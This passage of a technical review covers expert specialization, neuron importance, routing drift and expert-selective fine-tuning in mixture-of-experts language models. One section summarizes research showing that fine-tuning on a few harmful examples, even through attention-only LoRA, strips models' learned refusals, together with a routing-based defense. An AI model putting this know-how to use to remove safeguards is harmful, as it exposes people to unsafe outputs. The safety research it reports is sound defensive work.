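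If an expert had a single coherent domain, all 20 features would fall into one cluster. If they were assigned at random to 50 equal clusters, they would occupy 16.6 clusters on average (50 × (1 − 0.98²⁰)). The actual averages were 11.3 in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in layer 15 of OLMoE, about a third of the way from the random average to a single cluster.

This is good evidence that experts are not narrow specialists, but weaker evidence about whether they specialize in broad subjects. The features of an expert in medicine could fall into separate clusters for anatomy, diseases and procedures, so requiring one cluster is a strict test. Lasy and colleagues also assigned each feature to at most one expert, which removes shared features from some experts' lists and could make those lists look more or less varied than they are. The value expected by chance would be lower if the clusters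 were unequal in size, so the experts' features may be less related than the comparison suggests.

Individual experts seem to respond to unrelated kinds of text. For example, one expert in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b responds to words for bruises and other injuries, to code and scientific notation, to the ends of brand names, and to electronic components such as diodes.

The features also help measure how much routing depends on token identity. A classifier that used all active features predicted expert choices in the middle of gpt-oss-20b with an average F1 of 0.73, versus 0.30 for one that used only the current token. In OLMoE the scores were 0.74 and 0.56, so token identity explains much more of OLMoE's routing. In layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b, keeping one feature per token gave a score of 0.28 and keeping 128 gave 0.79. The choice of expert therefore usually depends on many features at once.

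### Testing the descriptions

RouterInterp is also a method for describing experts in words. For each of an expert's top 45 features, a language model compares passages where the feature is active and the router chose the expert with passages where the feature is active but the router did not. The model combines the patterns it finds into one description of the expert. A second model then uses the description to try to pick out 15 passages that involve the expert from among 100. Lasy and colleagues ran the same test on other methods. The last row of the table is based on the share of passages picked correctly.

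| Basis of the prediction | F1, gpt-oss-20b | F1, OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Description from 45 features | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Label from Herbst and colleagues' method | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| List of the expert's 100 most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Always answering "yes" | 0.26 | 0.26 |

The scores above 0.8 in *The Expert Strikes Back* are not comparable with these. That paper's test used equal numbers of positive and negative passages, so always answering "yes" would score 0.67. It also drew its positive passages from the expert's most extreme moments. On the harder test, 19% of the OLMoE labels made with Herbst and colleagues' method scored exactly zero because they were too narrow.

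But the harder test checks when the router chooses an expert, while Herbst and colleagues' labels describe when the expert has the most effect. The bracket expert receives all kinds of tokens, so even a perfect account of its effect would predict its routing badly. The descriptions from features also leave a lot unexplained. Their precision on gpt-oss-20b was 0.47, so more than half of the passages they selected were wrong.

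Lasy and colleagues repeated the Mixtral analysis on three layers of gpt-oss-20b, calculating routing preference ratios for about 10 million tokens from 16 parts of the Pile. Most ratios were close to 1, although some experts strongly preferred GitHub or arXiv. If each source had its own experts, most ratios would be near 0 and a few would be very high. Lasy and colleagues similarly argue that reports of experts for a language or a task show that an expert takes part in processing it, but not that the expert does nothing else.

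*SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) reports that, of 1,048,576 features, more than half in every layer had exactly one dominant expert, and none had more than four. The paper presents this as fine-grained specialization, but it is equally compatible with each expert doing many jobs, because there are so many more features than experts. Even in a layer with 896 experts, the number in Kimi K3, an average expert would dominate more than 580 features.

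### Domains in neurons spread over experts

If an expert has several jobs, different neurons may do them. Zhou and colleagues tested this by giving each neuron an importance score for each domain:

I = ‖w‖ × √( sum over tokens of (g × a)² )

Here, a is the neuron's activation, and g is the router's weight for its expert, which is 0 when the expert is not chosen. The length ‖w‖ of the neuron's column in W_down determines how strongly the neuron affects the hidden state. Suppose ‖w‖ is 2 and the expert processes two tokens, with g × a equal to 0.5 × 6 = 3 on one and 0.4 × 10 = 4 on the other. The score is then 2 × √(9 + 16) = 10.

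Zhou and colleagues used nine groups of text. Chat, math, medicine and Chinese each had one group of ordinary text and one of multiple-choice questions, and code had a single group. In every layer, they selected the 6.25% of neurons with the highest scores for each group. They then measured how much the selections overlapped between two separate samples of the same group and between different groups. Random selections would overlap by 6.25%.

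They also identified "enriched" experts, in which a group's share of the group-specific neurons is significantly larger than its share in the whole layer. The last two columns of the table show how much of the routing goes to these experts on new text. All figures are average percentages.

| Model | Overlap within a group | Overlap between groups | Group's neurons held by its top 10% of experts | Own group's routing to enriched experts | Other groups' routing to the same experts |
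|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 66.1 | 16.3 | 67.2 | 40.1 | 14.1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 66.2 | 19.5 | 73.2 | 30.8 | 11.7 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 66.4 | 19.3 | 74.2 | 32.1 | 11.4 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 69.7 | 18.7 | 68.7 | 35.8 | 16.2 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 57.8 | 15.2 | 42.5 | 26.5 | 22.9 |
| OLMoE | 74.3 | 23.7 | 64.3 | 30.1 | 16.6 |

The neurons that matter for a domain are thus fairly consistent, differ from those for other domains, and are concentrated in a minority of experts. But those experts are far from isolated. In Qwen3, they make up 16% of the layer's experts and receive 40% of the domain's routing, along with 14% of the routing from other domains.

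Some of this pattern comes from routing, because a neuron gains importance whenever its expert processes more of a domain's tokens. When Zhou and colleagues corrected for token counts, the top 10% of experts held only 36% to 50% of a domain's neurons. But overlap within domains was still 27 to 40 points higher than overlap between domains.

If every domain ranked the neurons inside an expert in the same order, the neurons selected for different domains could overlap by 29% to 49%, depending on the model. The actual overlap was 15% to 24%, so domains use partly different neurons even inside the experts they share.

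Vocabulary accounts for only part of the difference between domains. When Zhou and colleagues compared only tokens that occur in every domain, the overlap between domains in OLMoE doubled from 24% to 48%, but across the six models, 74% to 91% of the gap between same-domain and cross-domain overlap remained. However, the check used only 6 to 11 distinct tokens and did not separate subject from format. Ordinary text and multiple-choice questions from the same category shared only 35% of their neurons on average, while two samples in the same format shared 61% to 67%.

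To find out whether models need these neurons, Zhou and colleagues removed the top 10% for one domain at a time. Without the code neurons, all six models scored between 0% and 0.4% on two programming tests. When either of the two sets of math neurons was removed, they scored about 1% or less on GSM8K. Removing the 10% of neurons that mattered least across all domains changed these scores by less than five points.

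The models depend on the selected neurons, but Zhou and colleagues tested the removal of each domain's neurons only on tasks from that domain. Of the 6.25% of neurons selected for each domain, only 28% to 40% were exclusive to it. Removing the code neurons might therefore have also damaged the models' ability to do math, or even to write coherent text.

### Experts or neurons as the unit

These findings conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them. A single expert can receive many unrelated kinds of tokens, have its largest effect on one kind, and contain neurons that handle different domains. The high routing shares that Zhou and colleagues report also don't contradict the ratios near 1 in gpt-oss-20b, because those shares are for selected groups of experts in other models.

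The disagreement is over whether a short label can describe an expert. Herbst and colleagues' labels often describe an expert's strongest effects but not the rest of what it processes. The rest matters for isolation because altering an expert's weights affects every token that passes through it.

Better models will not necessarily have experts that are more specialized by meaning. *Investigating Expert Semantic Specialization in Mixture-of-Expert Models* measures this specialization with a Semantic Specialization Index based on sparse autoencoder features. The index did not move steadily in one direction during training, and it did not keep rising as models improved. The paper suggests that there may be an optimal level of specialization. Herbst and colleagues, however, expect the trend towards sparser routing to make models easier to interpret.

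If a domain's neurons are spread over mixed experts, retraining whole experts is imprecise. Each layer of Qwen3 has 98,304 neurons in 128 experts, and Zhou and colleagues selected 6,144 of them for each domain. On average, the 13 experts with the most selected neurons held about 4,130 of those neurons. Retraining these experts would change 9,984 neurons, 59% of which were not selected for the domain, and would miss about 2,000 selected neurons in other experts.

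Removing whole experts has the same problem, but removing single neurons is not always better. Zhou and colleagues compared the two as ways to shrink a model, using average scores on 11 tasks. GLM-4.7-Flash's score fell from 74.7 to 71.9 with a quarter of its neurons removed, and to 69.0 with a quarter of its experts removed. Qwen3's score fell from 78.5 to 60.8 with half of its experts removed, and to 52.7 with the better of two neuron methods. The text used to rank the neurons had a large effect. Ranking Qwen3's neurons on five kinds of generated text, instead of all eleven text groups, raised its score on one programming test from 4.0 to 66.8.

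An engineer could also fine-tune only a domain's neurons by freezing the weights of every other neuron in the same experts. The importance rankings appear stable enough to plan this. The median correlation between neuron rankings in the base and instruction-tuned models was 0.97 for OLMoE and 0.85 for Instella, another open model. But most of the selected neurons serve more than one domain, and superposition can spread a concept across many neurons, so training by neuron could reduce the side effects without eliminating them.

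These studies examined subjects, formats and tasks, not dispositions such as carelessness. One of Herbst and colleagues' failed labels tied a Qwen3 expert to philosophy, law and logic, but the expert also processed explanations and causal reasoning in technical, business and everyday text. This suggests that an expert can respond to a way of writing across many subjects. Such an expert could contribute to a disposition, but retraining it to correct careless explanations would also change how the model processes careful ones.

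## Where a fine-tuning update goes in a mixture-of-experts model

Ordinary fine-tuning can change every weight in the model. Each token trains the routers and shared parameters as well as the experts that process it, so a new behavior can end up partly in those experts and partly in components that all text uses.

### How one token's error reaches the weights

Training compares the model's prediction with the correct next token, then works backwards through the layers. At each mixture-of-experts layer, this produces a vector δ, which gives the change in the error for a small increase in each entry of the layer's output. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Router Drift Control*, derive what follows for models that weight their experts by Mixtral's rule. The gradient for expert i, meaning the change in the error per small change in each of its weights θ_i, is

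∂L/∂θ_i = g_i × J_iᵀ δ if the router chose expert i, and 0 otherwise

The matrix J_i describes how the expert's output changes with each of its weights, and g_i is the expert's routing weight. In the toy layer from the first section, experts 2 and 4 had routing weights of 0.731 and 0.269, so the token's error is weighted 2.7 times as heavily in expert 2's gradient as in expert 4's. Experts 1 and 3 receive no gradient from this token. Over a whole training set, an expert's gradient is the sum of the contributions from the tokens it processed.

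The routing weight sets how much each token contributes to an expert's gradient, but it doesn't determine how much the expert changes. Adam, the usual training algorithm, divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients, so an expert with small routing weights can still change about as much as the others.

The gradient for the router's score is

∂L/∂s_i = g_i × δ · (E_i(x) − o)

where o is the weighted sum of the chosen experts' outputs. Training raises the score of a chosen expert if its output would reduce the error more than the current mix does, and lowers it in the opposite case. The router's vector w_i changes by a multiple of the hidden state x.

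Suppose δ = (1, 0) in the toy layer, so the error increases with the first entry of the sum o, which is (2.92, 0.54). The score gradients are 0.79 for expert 2 and −0.79 for expert 4. A training step of size 0.1 with x = (1, 2) changes w₂ from (2, 0) to (1.92, −0.16) and w₄ from (−1, 1) to (−0.92, 1.16). Before this step, a second token with the hidden state (1, 1.4) went to experts 2 and 1, because expert 1 scored 0.6 and expert 4 scored 0.4. After it, expert 4 scores 0.70 and replaces expert 1, so training on the first token has changed where the second is routed.

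In plain gradient descent, the change in the second token's score is

change in s_i = −(step size) × (score gradient) × (x · x′)

where x′ is the second token's hidden state. Tokens that resemble the training data shift the most, and a token whose hidden state is perpendicular to x doesn't shift at all.

Fine-tuning can also change the scores of unchosen experts. OLMoE applies the softmax to all the experts, so every expert's score affects the weights of the chosen ones. A load-balancing loss, if developers keep it during fine-tuning, also adjusts every score. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *When Are Experts Misrouted?* that this loss can push a token towards an expert regardless of how well that expert would handle it.

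A model's predictions don't show which experts a training example changed. Jin and colleagues describe two experts that give the same output for a token. The model predicts the same next token whichever expert the router picks, but training updates only the chosen one. Two training runs could therefore produce the same behavior but store it in different experts.

### How widely the update spreads

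If a router picked 8 of 64 experts uniformly at random for each token, a given expert would have an 87.5% chance (56/64) of not receiving a particular token, and a less than 1% chance of receiving none of 35 tokens. A single 100-token example would almost certainly train all 1,024 experts in an OLMoE-sized model. Real routing is more selective, so the experts used most for a domain get more of the update, but a training set of thousands of examples will normally reach many other experts too.

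The change can then affect unrelated text in four ways:

1. An expert that learned from the training examples also processes other domains. For any token it receives, the layer's output changes by g_i × (new E_i(x) − old E_i(x)), if the routing weight stays the same.
2. Every token uses the shared parameters, which have changed too.
3. Altered outputs become part of the hidden states that later layers process, including layers whose own weights have not changed.
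4. Altered hidden states or router weights send tokens to different experts, which is routing drift.

Updating an expert may have little effect on some of the tokens routed to it. Plain gradient descent changes the expert's input weights only along the hidden states of its training tokens, so the change barely affects a token whose hidden state is nearly perpendicular to theirs. But hidden states usually share a common component, so few are perpendicular to those of the training tokens.

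### How often unrelated tokens avoid the changed experts

The next calculation is an illustration, not a measurement. It assumes a 16-layer model that chooses 8 of 64 experts per layer, with uniform and independent choices. If fine-tuning changed eight experts in each layer, an unrelated token would avoid all eight in one layer with probability

C(56, 8) / C(64, 8) = 0.321

C(n, 8) is the number of ways to choose eight experts from n. The probability that a token avoids the changed experts in all 16 layers is 0.321¹⁶, or about one in 80 million. The last two rows of the table assume that unrelated tokens choose each changed expert 1.25% of the time, a tenth of the uniform rate of 12.5%.

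| Changed experts per layer | Rate of use by unrelated tokens | Tokens that avoid them in one layer | Tokens that avoid them in all 16 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Uniform | 32% | 1 in 80 million |
| 1 | Uniform | 87.5% | 12% |
| 8 | A tenth of uniform | 90% | 20% |
| 1 | A tenth of uniform | 98.75% | 82% |

How often text avoids the changed experts depends heavily on the number of experts and how selective the router is. In a real model, routing choices are also correlated across tokens and layers, so some kinds of text might avoid those experts much more often than the table suggests, and others much less.

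The 82% figure is for one token, but a token can also pick up effects of the change from earlier tokens through attention. Under the same assumptions, a ten-token question would avoid the changed experts entirely 13% of the time, and a 100-token text would do so about once in 550 million times. Most of these indirect effects could be tiny, since they depend on how much the experts' outputs changed and how strongly later tokens attend to the affected tokens.

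Some rarely used experts have a large effect on the whole text. Language models often direct much of their attention to the first few tokens, whatever those tokens are, a pattern known as an attention sink. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (Aleksandrov, Bashirov et al., 2026) traces the sink in Qwen3-30B-A3B to extreme outputs from three "super experts", one in each of layers 1 to 3. The router sends each of them 0.1 to 1.3 times as many tokens as it would if it spread tokens evenly across experts. In all 232 chat inputs the researchers checked, these experts had their largest output on the same token of the chat format, regardless of content.

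The unmodified model gave no readable answers in a comment-labeling task when the three experts were switched off. Fine-tuning that altered one of them could affect text on any subject, including tokens that the router never sends to it. Low usage alone therefore does not make an expert a safe place for a new behavior.

### Routing drift when only attention changes

The clearest evidence that fine-tuning can bypass the experts comes from a safety paper, *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*. Kim, Song and colleagues (2025) took models that had learned to refuse harmful requests and fine-tuned them on 5,000 ordinary task examples mixed with 500 harmful ones. They then measured the share of responses to harmful requests that a separate safety model judged unsafe.

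The experiments used LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small added correction to selected matrices, in this case only the attention matrices. OLMoE had about 1 million trainable parameters, 0.015% of the model, and none were in its experts or routers. Its share of unsafe responses still rose from 0% to 62%. Full fine-tuning, which can also change the experts and routers, raised the share to 58%. LoRA had not changed any expert's weights, so restoring the experts' original weights could not have removed the unsafe behavior.

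The routing also changed, because the altered attention fed different hidden states to the unchanged routers. Kim and colleagues measured this drift for a harmful request as the KL divergence between the experts' softmax values before and after fine-tuning, taken at the request's last token. If two experts go from values of 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.5 each, the drift is 0.19. The drift can rise even if the router still chooses the same experts.

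Drift was larger in the upper layers and grew during training, as did the share of unsafe responses. Both also grew when the researchers trained on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset that wasn't meant to cause harm, though unsafe responses increased less. The strong correlation between drift and harm is weak evidence of a causal link, since any two quantities that rise during training will correlate.

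Their defense, SafeMoE, is a better test. It trains the model to reduce the drift, averaged over 100 harmful requests and all layers. By default, this correction runs once per pass through the fine-tuning data. Dividing the router's scores by a number below 1 before the softmax concentrates the penalty on the experts that originally ranked highest. The table shows the percentage of unsafe responses.

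| Model | Training data | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | With SafeMoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | Dialogue summaries and harmful examples | 0 | 62 | 5 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | Dialogue summaries and harmful examples | 3 | 49 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Dialogue summaries and harmful examples | 0 | 70 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Harmful examples only | 2 | 84 | 7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Harmful examples only | 1 | 67 | 4 |
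| Mixtral 8x22B | Harmful examples only | 7 | 78 | 8 |

The penalty had little effect on the intended task. OLMoE scored 48.9 on summarizing dialogues with the penalty and 49.3 without it. Training took about 2% longer with the penalty. Penalizing drift only in the upper half of OLMoE's layers worked about as well as penalizing it in every layer. The defense was weaker when the ordinary examples were database queries. In that case, OLMoE still gave unsafe responses to 17% of harmful requests, down from 64%.

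Kim and colleagues conclude that safety depends on sending harmful requests to the right experts. But to restore the original router scores, SafeMoE has to train attention to produce hidden states closer to the original ones. Those hidden states may also encode that a request is harmful, and later layers could use that information regardless of which experts the router picks. A more direct test would keep the fine-tuned weights and force harmful requests through their original experts.

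### Whether drift itself causes harm

*Routing Drift Alone Does Not Diagnose Failure in Merged MoE LLMs* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports that kind of test on merged models, though not for safety. Merging combines separately fine-tuned copies of a model, for example by averaging their weights. In merged versions of OLMoE, DeepSeekMoE and Qwen3, 26.5% to 54.3% of the sets of experts chosen for each token at each layer differed from those in the fine-tuned source model.

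To find out why, the researchers separately swapped the hidden states and the router weights between the source and merged models. For 77.7% to 96.9% of the changed expert sets, swapping the hidden states changed the choice of experts and swapping the router weights did not. The reverse was true for at most 1.8%. Freezing the routers would therefore have prevented little of this drift. The researchers tested one layer at a time, so the results don't rule out that the hidden states differed partly because earlier layers had routed the token differently.

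Restoring the source model's routes did not reliably help. On science questions, accuracy changed by between −1.6 and +1.2 percentage points, and every confidence interval included zero. The method can detect large routing damage. When Wang, Gu and colleagues scrambled the router scores in four layers of OLMoE, restoring the routes raised accuracy by 12.5 to 14.8 points. But the tests used only 64 to 256 questions per model, so they could have missed small effects.

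Different routes may do little harm because they can produce similar results. When the set of selected experts changed, the new experts' outputs were very different from those of the experts they replaced, with an average cosine similarity below 0.1 even for the most similar pair. Yet the weighted sums from the old and new sets had an average similarity of 0.90 to 0.98. Unlike the comparison in *MoE Lens*, these figures leave out the hidden state that the experts add to. The experts shared by both sets explain some of this similarity, but random sets with the same overlap and routing weights scored 0.11 to 0.15 lower.

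These results mean that measuring drift isn't enough to show that fine-tuning has damaged a behavior. The safety findings could still hold, because refusing a request might depend on particular experts more than answering a science question does.

Drift also complicates reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and training favors the better ones. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that after each update to Qwen3-30B-A3B, about 10% of the experts used for the same response changed. An expert that helped produce an answer may then get no training signal from it. Jin and colleagues discarded the 8% of responses with the most drift, which raised accuracy on two math contests by an average of 5.5 points when the training answers came from slightly outdated versions of the model. Accuracy on logic puzzles fell from 53.7% to 53.0%. High-drift responses may be unusual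 in other ways, so the improvement doesn't prove that routing drift was the problem.

### Learning a task with the routers alone

Training the routers can also change a model's behavior while every expert stays frozen. Aleksandrov and colleagues trained only the 48 routers of Qwen3-30B-A3B to label online comments as toxic, obscene, threatening, insulting or attacking someone's identity. The routers hold 12.6 million weights, about 0.04% of the model. After training on 1,000 comments, the model's F1 score rose from 0.461 to 0.800, while only 8% of the routing for comment tokens moved to different experts.

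The starting score was low, since giving no labels would score 0.328. Switching off the least-used half of the experts in each layer, without any training, raised the score by about 0.11. The model apparently already had much of the necessary ability, and the new routes helped it use that ability.

In another experiment, Aleksandrov and colleagues improved performance on the same task by training artificial prompt tokens, which also changed the routing. Copying the new routes for the user's message into the original model reproduced little of the improvement. So fine-tuning can work through routing, or it can change routing mostly as a side effect.

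For reasoning, the effects of training routers alone have been smaller. Yoon and colleagues took correct solutions that Qwen3-30B-A3B had written to hard math problems and tried 32 alternative last-layer routes for each token. They focused on the 6.9% of tokens to which the alternatives gave an average probability of 50% or less. The model's usual route gave these tokens a probability of 40.2%, and the best route tested gave 60.6%. Part of that gap is inevitable because they picked the best of 33 routes, including the usual one, after seeing which token was correct.

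Yoon and colleagues then trained the last layer's router to prefer routes that gave the correct token a higher probability. The training used about 2,000 correct solutions and updated less than 0.001% of the model's parameters. On two sets of math contest problems, both Qwen3 and gpt-oss-20b became slightly more likely to solve a problem at least once in several attempts. The researchers present this as proof that rerouting can help, not as a practical training method.

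It is less clear why the new router helped. With it, the model gave the difficult tokens in the original model's solutions an average probability of 35.0%, down from 37.5%, though the set of tokens that counted as difficult also changed slightly. The small improvement in solving problems may therefore not have come from better predictions of those tokens.

If a behavior comes from training only the routers, the experts' weights are unchanged, so restoring them would do nothing. An engineer would have to restore the routers instead. The routers also direct text from every other domain, so their new weights can change the routes of unrelated text.

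### From routing to attention

A change in routing can also alter how tokens exchange information. In *Attention-Aware Routing*, Kosmopoulou, Tsetsilas and colleagues (2026) gave OLMoE's routers a second input, the current token's attention to the tokens just before it. They trained only the routing parameters, on about 220,000 instruction examples, and compared the result with a model whose ordinary routers had received the same training.

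Adding the new input from layer 9 onwards increased attention to the first token from layer 10 onwards. The effect starts one layer later because attention in layer 9 runs before that layer's experts, so layer 10's attention is the first to receive the altered hidden states. The experiment provides evidence that the effect is measurable and consistently strengthens the attention sink.

The best version raised accuracy on the GSM8K math problems to 55.4%, from 52.0% with ordinary router training. Ordinary router training had barely improved on the original 51.3%, so training routers alone does not always have a large effect. Kosmopoulou and colleagues suggest that the stronger attention sink may help with math, but they did not test this separately from the other effects of the new routing.

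The side effects depended on which layers used the new input. When every layer used it, average accuracy on MMLU fell by 2.1 points. With a window of 20 previous tokens, accuracy rose by 0.6 points in math but fell by 3.4 in biology and 3.1 in philosophy. Using the new input only from layer 9 onward avoided the overall loss on MMLU and kept the improvement in math. The experts' weights were the same in both versions, so changes to routing alone lowered accuracy in subjects that depend on factual recall.

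## What fine-tuning chosen experts has shown

An engineer can fine-tune only the experts that a new task uses most and freeze the routers and shared parameters. Researchers developed this approach to save memory and limit forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities during fine-tuning. It began with Expert-Specialized Fine-Tuning (ESFT), which Wang, Chen and colleagues introduced in *Let the Expert Stick to His Last* (2024).

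"Let the Expert Stick to His Last" used DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which has two shared experts and 64 routed experts in each layer and sends each token to six of the routed experts. Before any fine-tuning, the paper compared the six most-used routed experts across samples of text. Two samples from the same task had nearly all six in common, while samples from different tasks shared almost none.

### How ESFT chooses experts

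ESFT runs 32 sequences of 4,096 tokens from the training data through the model and scores every routed expert in each layer. It can use either of two scores:

average gate score of expert i = average of g_i over the sampled tokens

token selection ratio of expert i = (share of sampled tokens sent to expert i) / k

The routing weight g_i counts as 0 for tokens not routed to the expert. Dividing by k makes the token selection ratios in a layer add up to 1. ESFT then selects the highest-scoring experts in each layer until their scores add up to at least a threshold p.

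Suppose a layer has six experts and k = 2, and the sample has ten tokens, so the router makes 20 choices. Each token's two routing weights add up to 1.

| Expert | Tokens received | Average weight when chosen | Token selection ratio | Average gate score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
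| 6 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

With p = 0.5, both scores select experts 1 and 2. With p = 0.3, the token selection ratio selects only expert 1, which receives the most tokens, and the gate score selects only expert 2, which has more weight in the layer's output.

Fine-tuning then updates only the selected experts, leaving attention, embeddings, routers, shared experts and the other routed experts unchanged. The routers can still send any token to any expert during and after training.

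Wang and colleagues set the threshold p to 0.2 for the token selection ratio and 0.1 for the gate score, which selected 5% to 15% of the experts in most layers and tasks. At a threshold of 0.2, the trained experts receive only about a fifth of the router's selections on the task's own text, and frozen experts receive the rest. The tokens routed to the largest number of trained experts were often typical of the task, such as digits in math, "const" in code, and the Chinese words for "plaintiff" and "defendant" in legal cases.

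### Scores on new tasks and old ones

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each of six tasks: math, code, turning spoken-style commands into structured data, summarizing customer service calls, predicting legal judgments, and translating Cherokee into English. They measured general ability with seven other benchmarks, including MMLU, and compared ESFT with full fine-tuning and with LoRA applied throughout the model.

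In the main experiment, half of the training data came from the model's earlier instruction training, to reduce forgetting. The last two columns of the table show results from training on task data alone. The final column gives the average math and code score of models trained on the other four tasks.

| Method | Trained tasks | General ability | General ability, task data only | Math and code after other tasks |
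|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 33.6 | 62.4 | 62.4 | 40.5 |
| Full fine-tuning | 51.0 | 58.8 | 58.5 | 31.5 |
| LoRA | 44.9 | 59.1 | 55.0 | 28.1 |
| ESFT, token selection ratio | 49.4 | 61.5 | 62.3 | 39.7 |
| ESFT, gate score | 50.2 | 60.6 | 62.2 | 39.8 |

ESFT achieved more than 90% of full fine-tuning's improvement on the trained tasks and lost much less general ability. The last column, which is the most relevant to isolation, shows that full fine-tuning on tasks such as translation and summarizing lowered the model's math and code scores by 9 points, while ESFT lowered them by less than 1.

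The comparison doesn't show that choosing the right experts caused this difference. ESFT also trained far fewer weights, an average of 1.4 billion out of 15.7 billion, and used a third of the learning rate used in full fine-tuning. Either could reduce forgetting regardless of what the experts do. But the number of trained weights can't be the whole explanation, because LoRA also trains relatively few and forgot more than full fine-tuning when it used task data alone. LoRA's matrices alter attention and every expert, so a small number of trained weights can still change how the model processes all text.

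### Random experts and shared parameters

To test the selection, Wang and colleagues replaced the chosen experts with the same number of random ones in each layer. The average score on the trained tasks fell by 2.8 points when the replaced experts had been chosen by token selection ratio, and by 4.4 when they had been chosen by gate score. More than half of each drop came from Cherokee translation, where the score fell by 13.5 and 20.4 points respectively.

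Fine-tuning random experts still achieved roughly three quarters or more of ESFT's improvement, with average scores of about 46.6 and 45.8, compared with 33.6 before fine-tuning. Many different sets of experts can apparently learn a new task, although some sets work better.

After training random experts, Wang and colleagues reported results only for the trained tasks, not for general ability, so the study can't show whether choosing relevant experts reduces forgetting or whether training any small set would do the same.

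They did measure general ability while varying which other parts of the model they trained. In the next table, "other parameters" means attention, embeddings and routers, and the experts were chosen by token selection ratio.

| Trained parts | Trained parameters | Trained tasks | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 15.7 billion | 51.0 | 58.8 |
| Chosen experts, shared experts, other parameters | 2.7 billion | 50.8 | 60.3 |
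| Chosen experts, shared experts | 1.85 billion | 49.8 | 60.7 |
| Chosen experts only | 1.4 billion | 49.4 | 61.5 |
| Shared experts, other parameters | 1.3 billion | 49.0 | 60.0 |
| Shared experts only | 0.45 billion | 47.4 | 61.2 |

Training 1.4 billion parameters in chosen experts gave a general score of 61.5, while training 1.3 billion in parts that every token uses gave 60.0. Since the parameter counts are nearly the same, this is some evidence that the location of the change matters as well as its size.

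But training only the shared experts gave a score of 61.2, almost the same as training only the chosen ones. Every token passes through the shared experts, so updating them affects text on every subject. A model can therefore have good general scores after fine-tuning even if the update wasn't isolated by subject.

Small experts also seem to help ESFT. Wang and colleagues tied routed experts together in groups of two or four to imitate a model with fewer, larger experts, and ESFT's math performance fell more than full fine-tuning's did.

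### Random controls in later studies

Later methods combine expert selection with LoRA. In *HELLoRA*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attached LoRA matrices to the most-used experts in each layer, and also to attention and the routers. In *MoE-Sieve*, Manzoni (2026) independently tested almost the same method. Both studies fine-tuned OLMoE on GSM8K and compared training the most-used experts with training random ones.

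Wei and colleagues found that fine-tuning eight random experts per layer gave slightly higher accuracy (27.1%) than fine-tuning all 64 (26.4%). They take this as a sign that limiting the update itself helps, because experts rarely used for the task get noisy training signals. Fine-tuning the eight least-used experts gave 25.9%, and fine-tuning the eight most-used gave 29.5%.

Manzoni got results similar to the other study's when training eight busy experts (29.1%) or eight random ones (27.0%), but got 30.4% when training all the experts. The two studies therefore differ only in their results for training all the experts. The claim that training fewer experts improves accuracy, even when they are chosen at random, depends on the lower of those two results. Manzoni needed to train the 16 busiest experts to match full LoRA, while 16 random ones reached only 27.9%.

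Marsili, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation*, chose experts without using any data from the target domain. Their method, ExpertLens, multiplies each expert's router vector by the output matrix that normally converts a hidden state into a score for every token:

z_i = U w_i

A language model then judges whether each of the ten highest-scoring tokens relates to a domain, and ExpertLens selects the expert if at least nine do. This can work because, as Ahrac and colleagues showed, a router vector comes to resemble the hidden states its expert processes. However, the labels are noisy. The method counted tokens such as "ly" and "ness" as medical.

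Marsili and colleagues used ExpertLens to select experts in Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, a model that processes images and text, and trained them on math, then medicine, then remote sensing (satellite and aerial images). As controls, they trained the same number of experts chosen at random, once from all experts and once from only those ExpertLens had rejected. Training the rejected experts worked as well as training the selected ones for math, but worse for medicine and remote sensing.

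Khandelwal, Mosbach and colleagues (2026) report a fifth random control in *Leveraging Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models for Efficient Language Adaptation*. They adapted a multilingual version of OLMoE to six new languages and tested whether it assigned higher probability to grammatical sentences than to ungrammatical ones.

| Study | Test | Chosen experts | Random experts | Full fine-tuning, or LoRA on all experts |
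|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Six tasks | 49.4 | 46.6 | 51.0 |
| Wei and colleagues | Math | 29.5 | 27.1 | 26.4 |
| Manzoni | Math | 29.1 | 27.0 | 30.4 |
| Khandelwal and colleagues | Grammar | 78.7 | 73.8 | 89.7 |
| Marsili and colleagues | Math | 64.6 | 60.8 | 63.8 |
| Marsili and colleagues | Medicine | 53.7 | 52.0 | 53.6 |
| Marsili and colleagues | Remote sensing | 51.9 | 51.3 | 51.6 |

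Fine-tuning chosen experts beat fine-tuning random ones in every row of the table, usually by two to five points. Routing statistics and router weights therefore contain information about where a model can learn a task efficiently. But every score is for the task the model was learning, so the table doesn't show whether fine-tuning random experts causes more forgetting.

The closest thing to such a control is a second experiment by Marsili and colleagues, on the smaller model Kimi-VL. They tested it on all three domains only after it had finished training on the last one. On math, which came first, training random experts gave about the same score as full fine-tuning (40.2 and 40.0), and training chosen experts gave a slightly higher one (41.5). These scores don't separate how much math the model learned from how much it later forgot.

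### Several domains in one model

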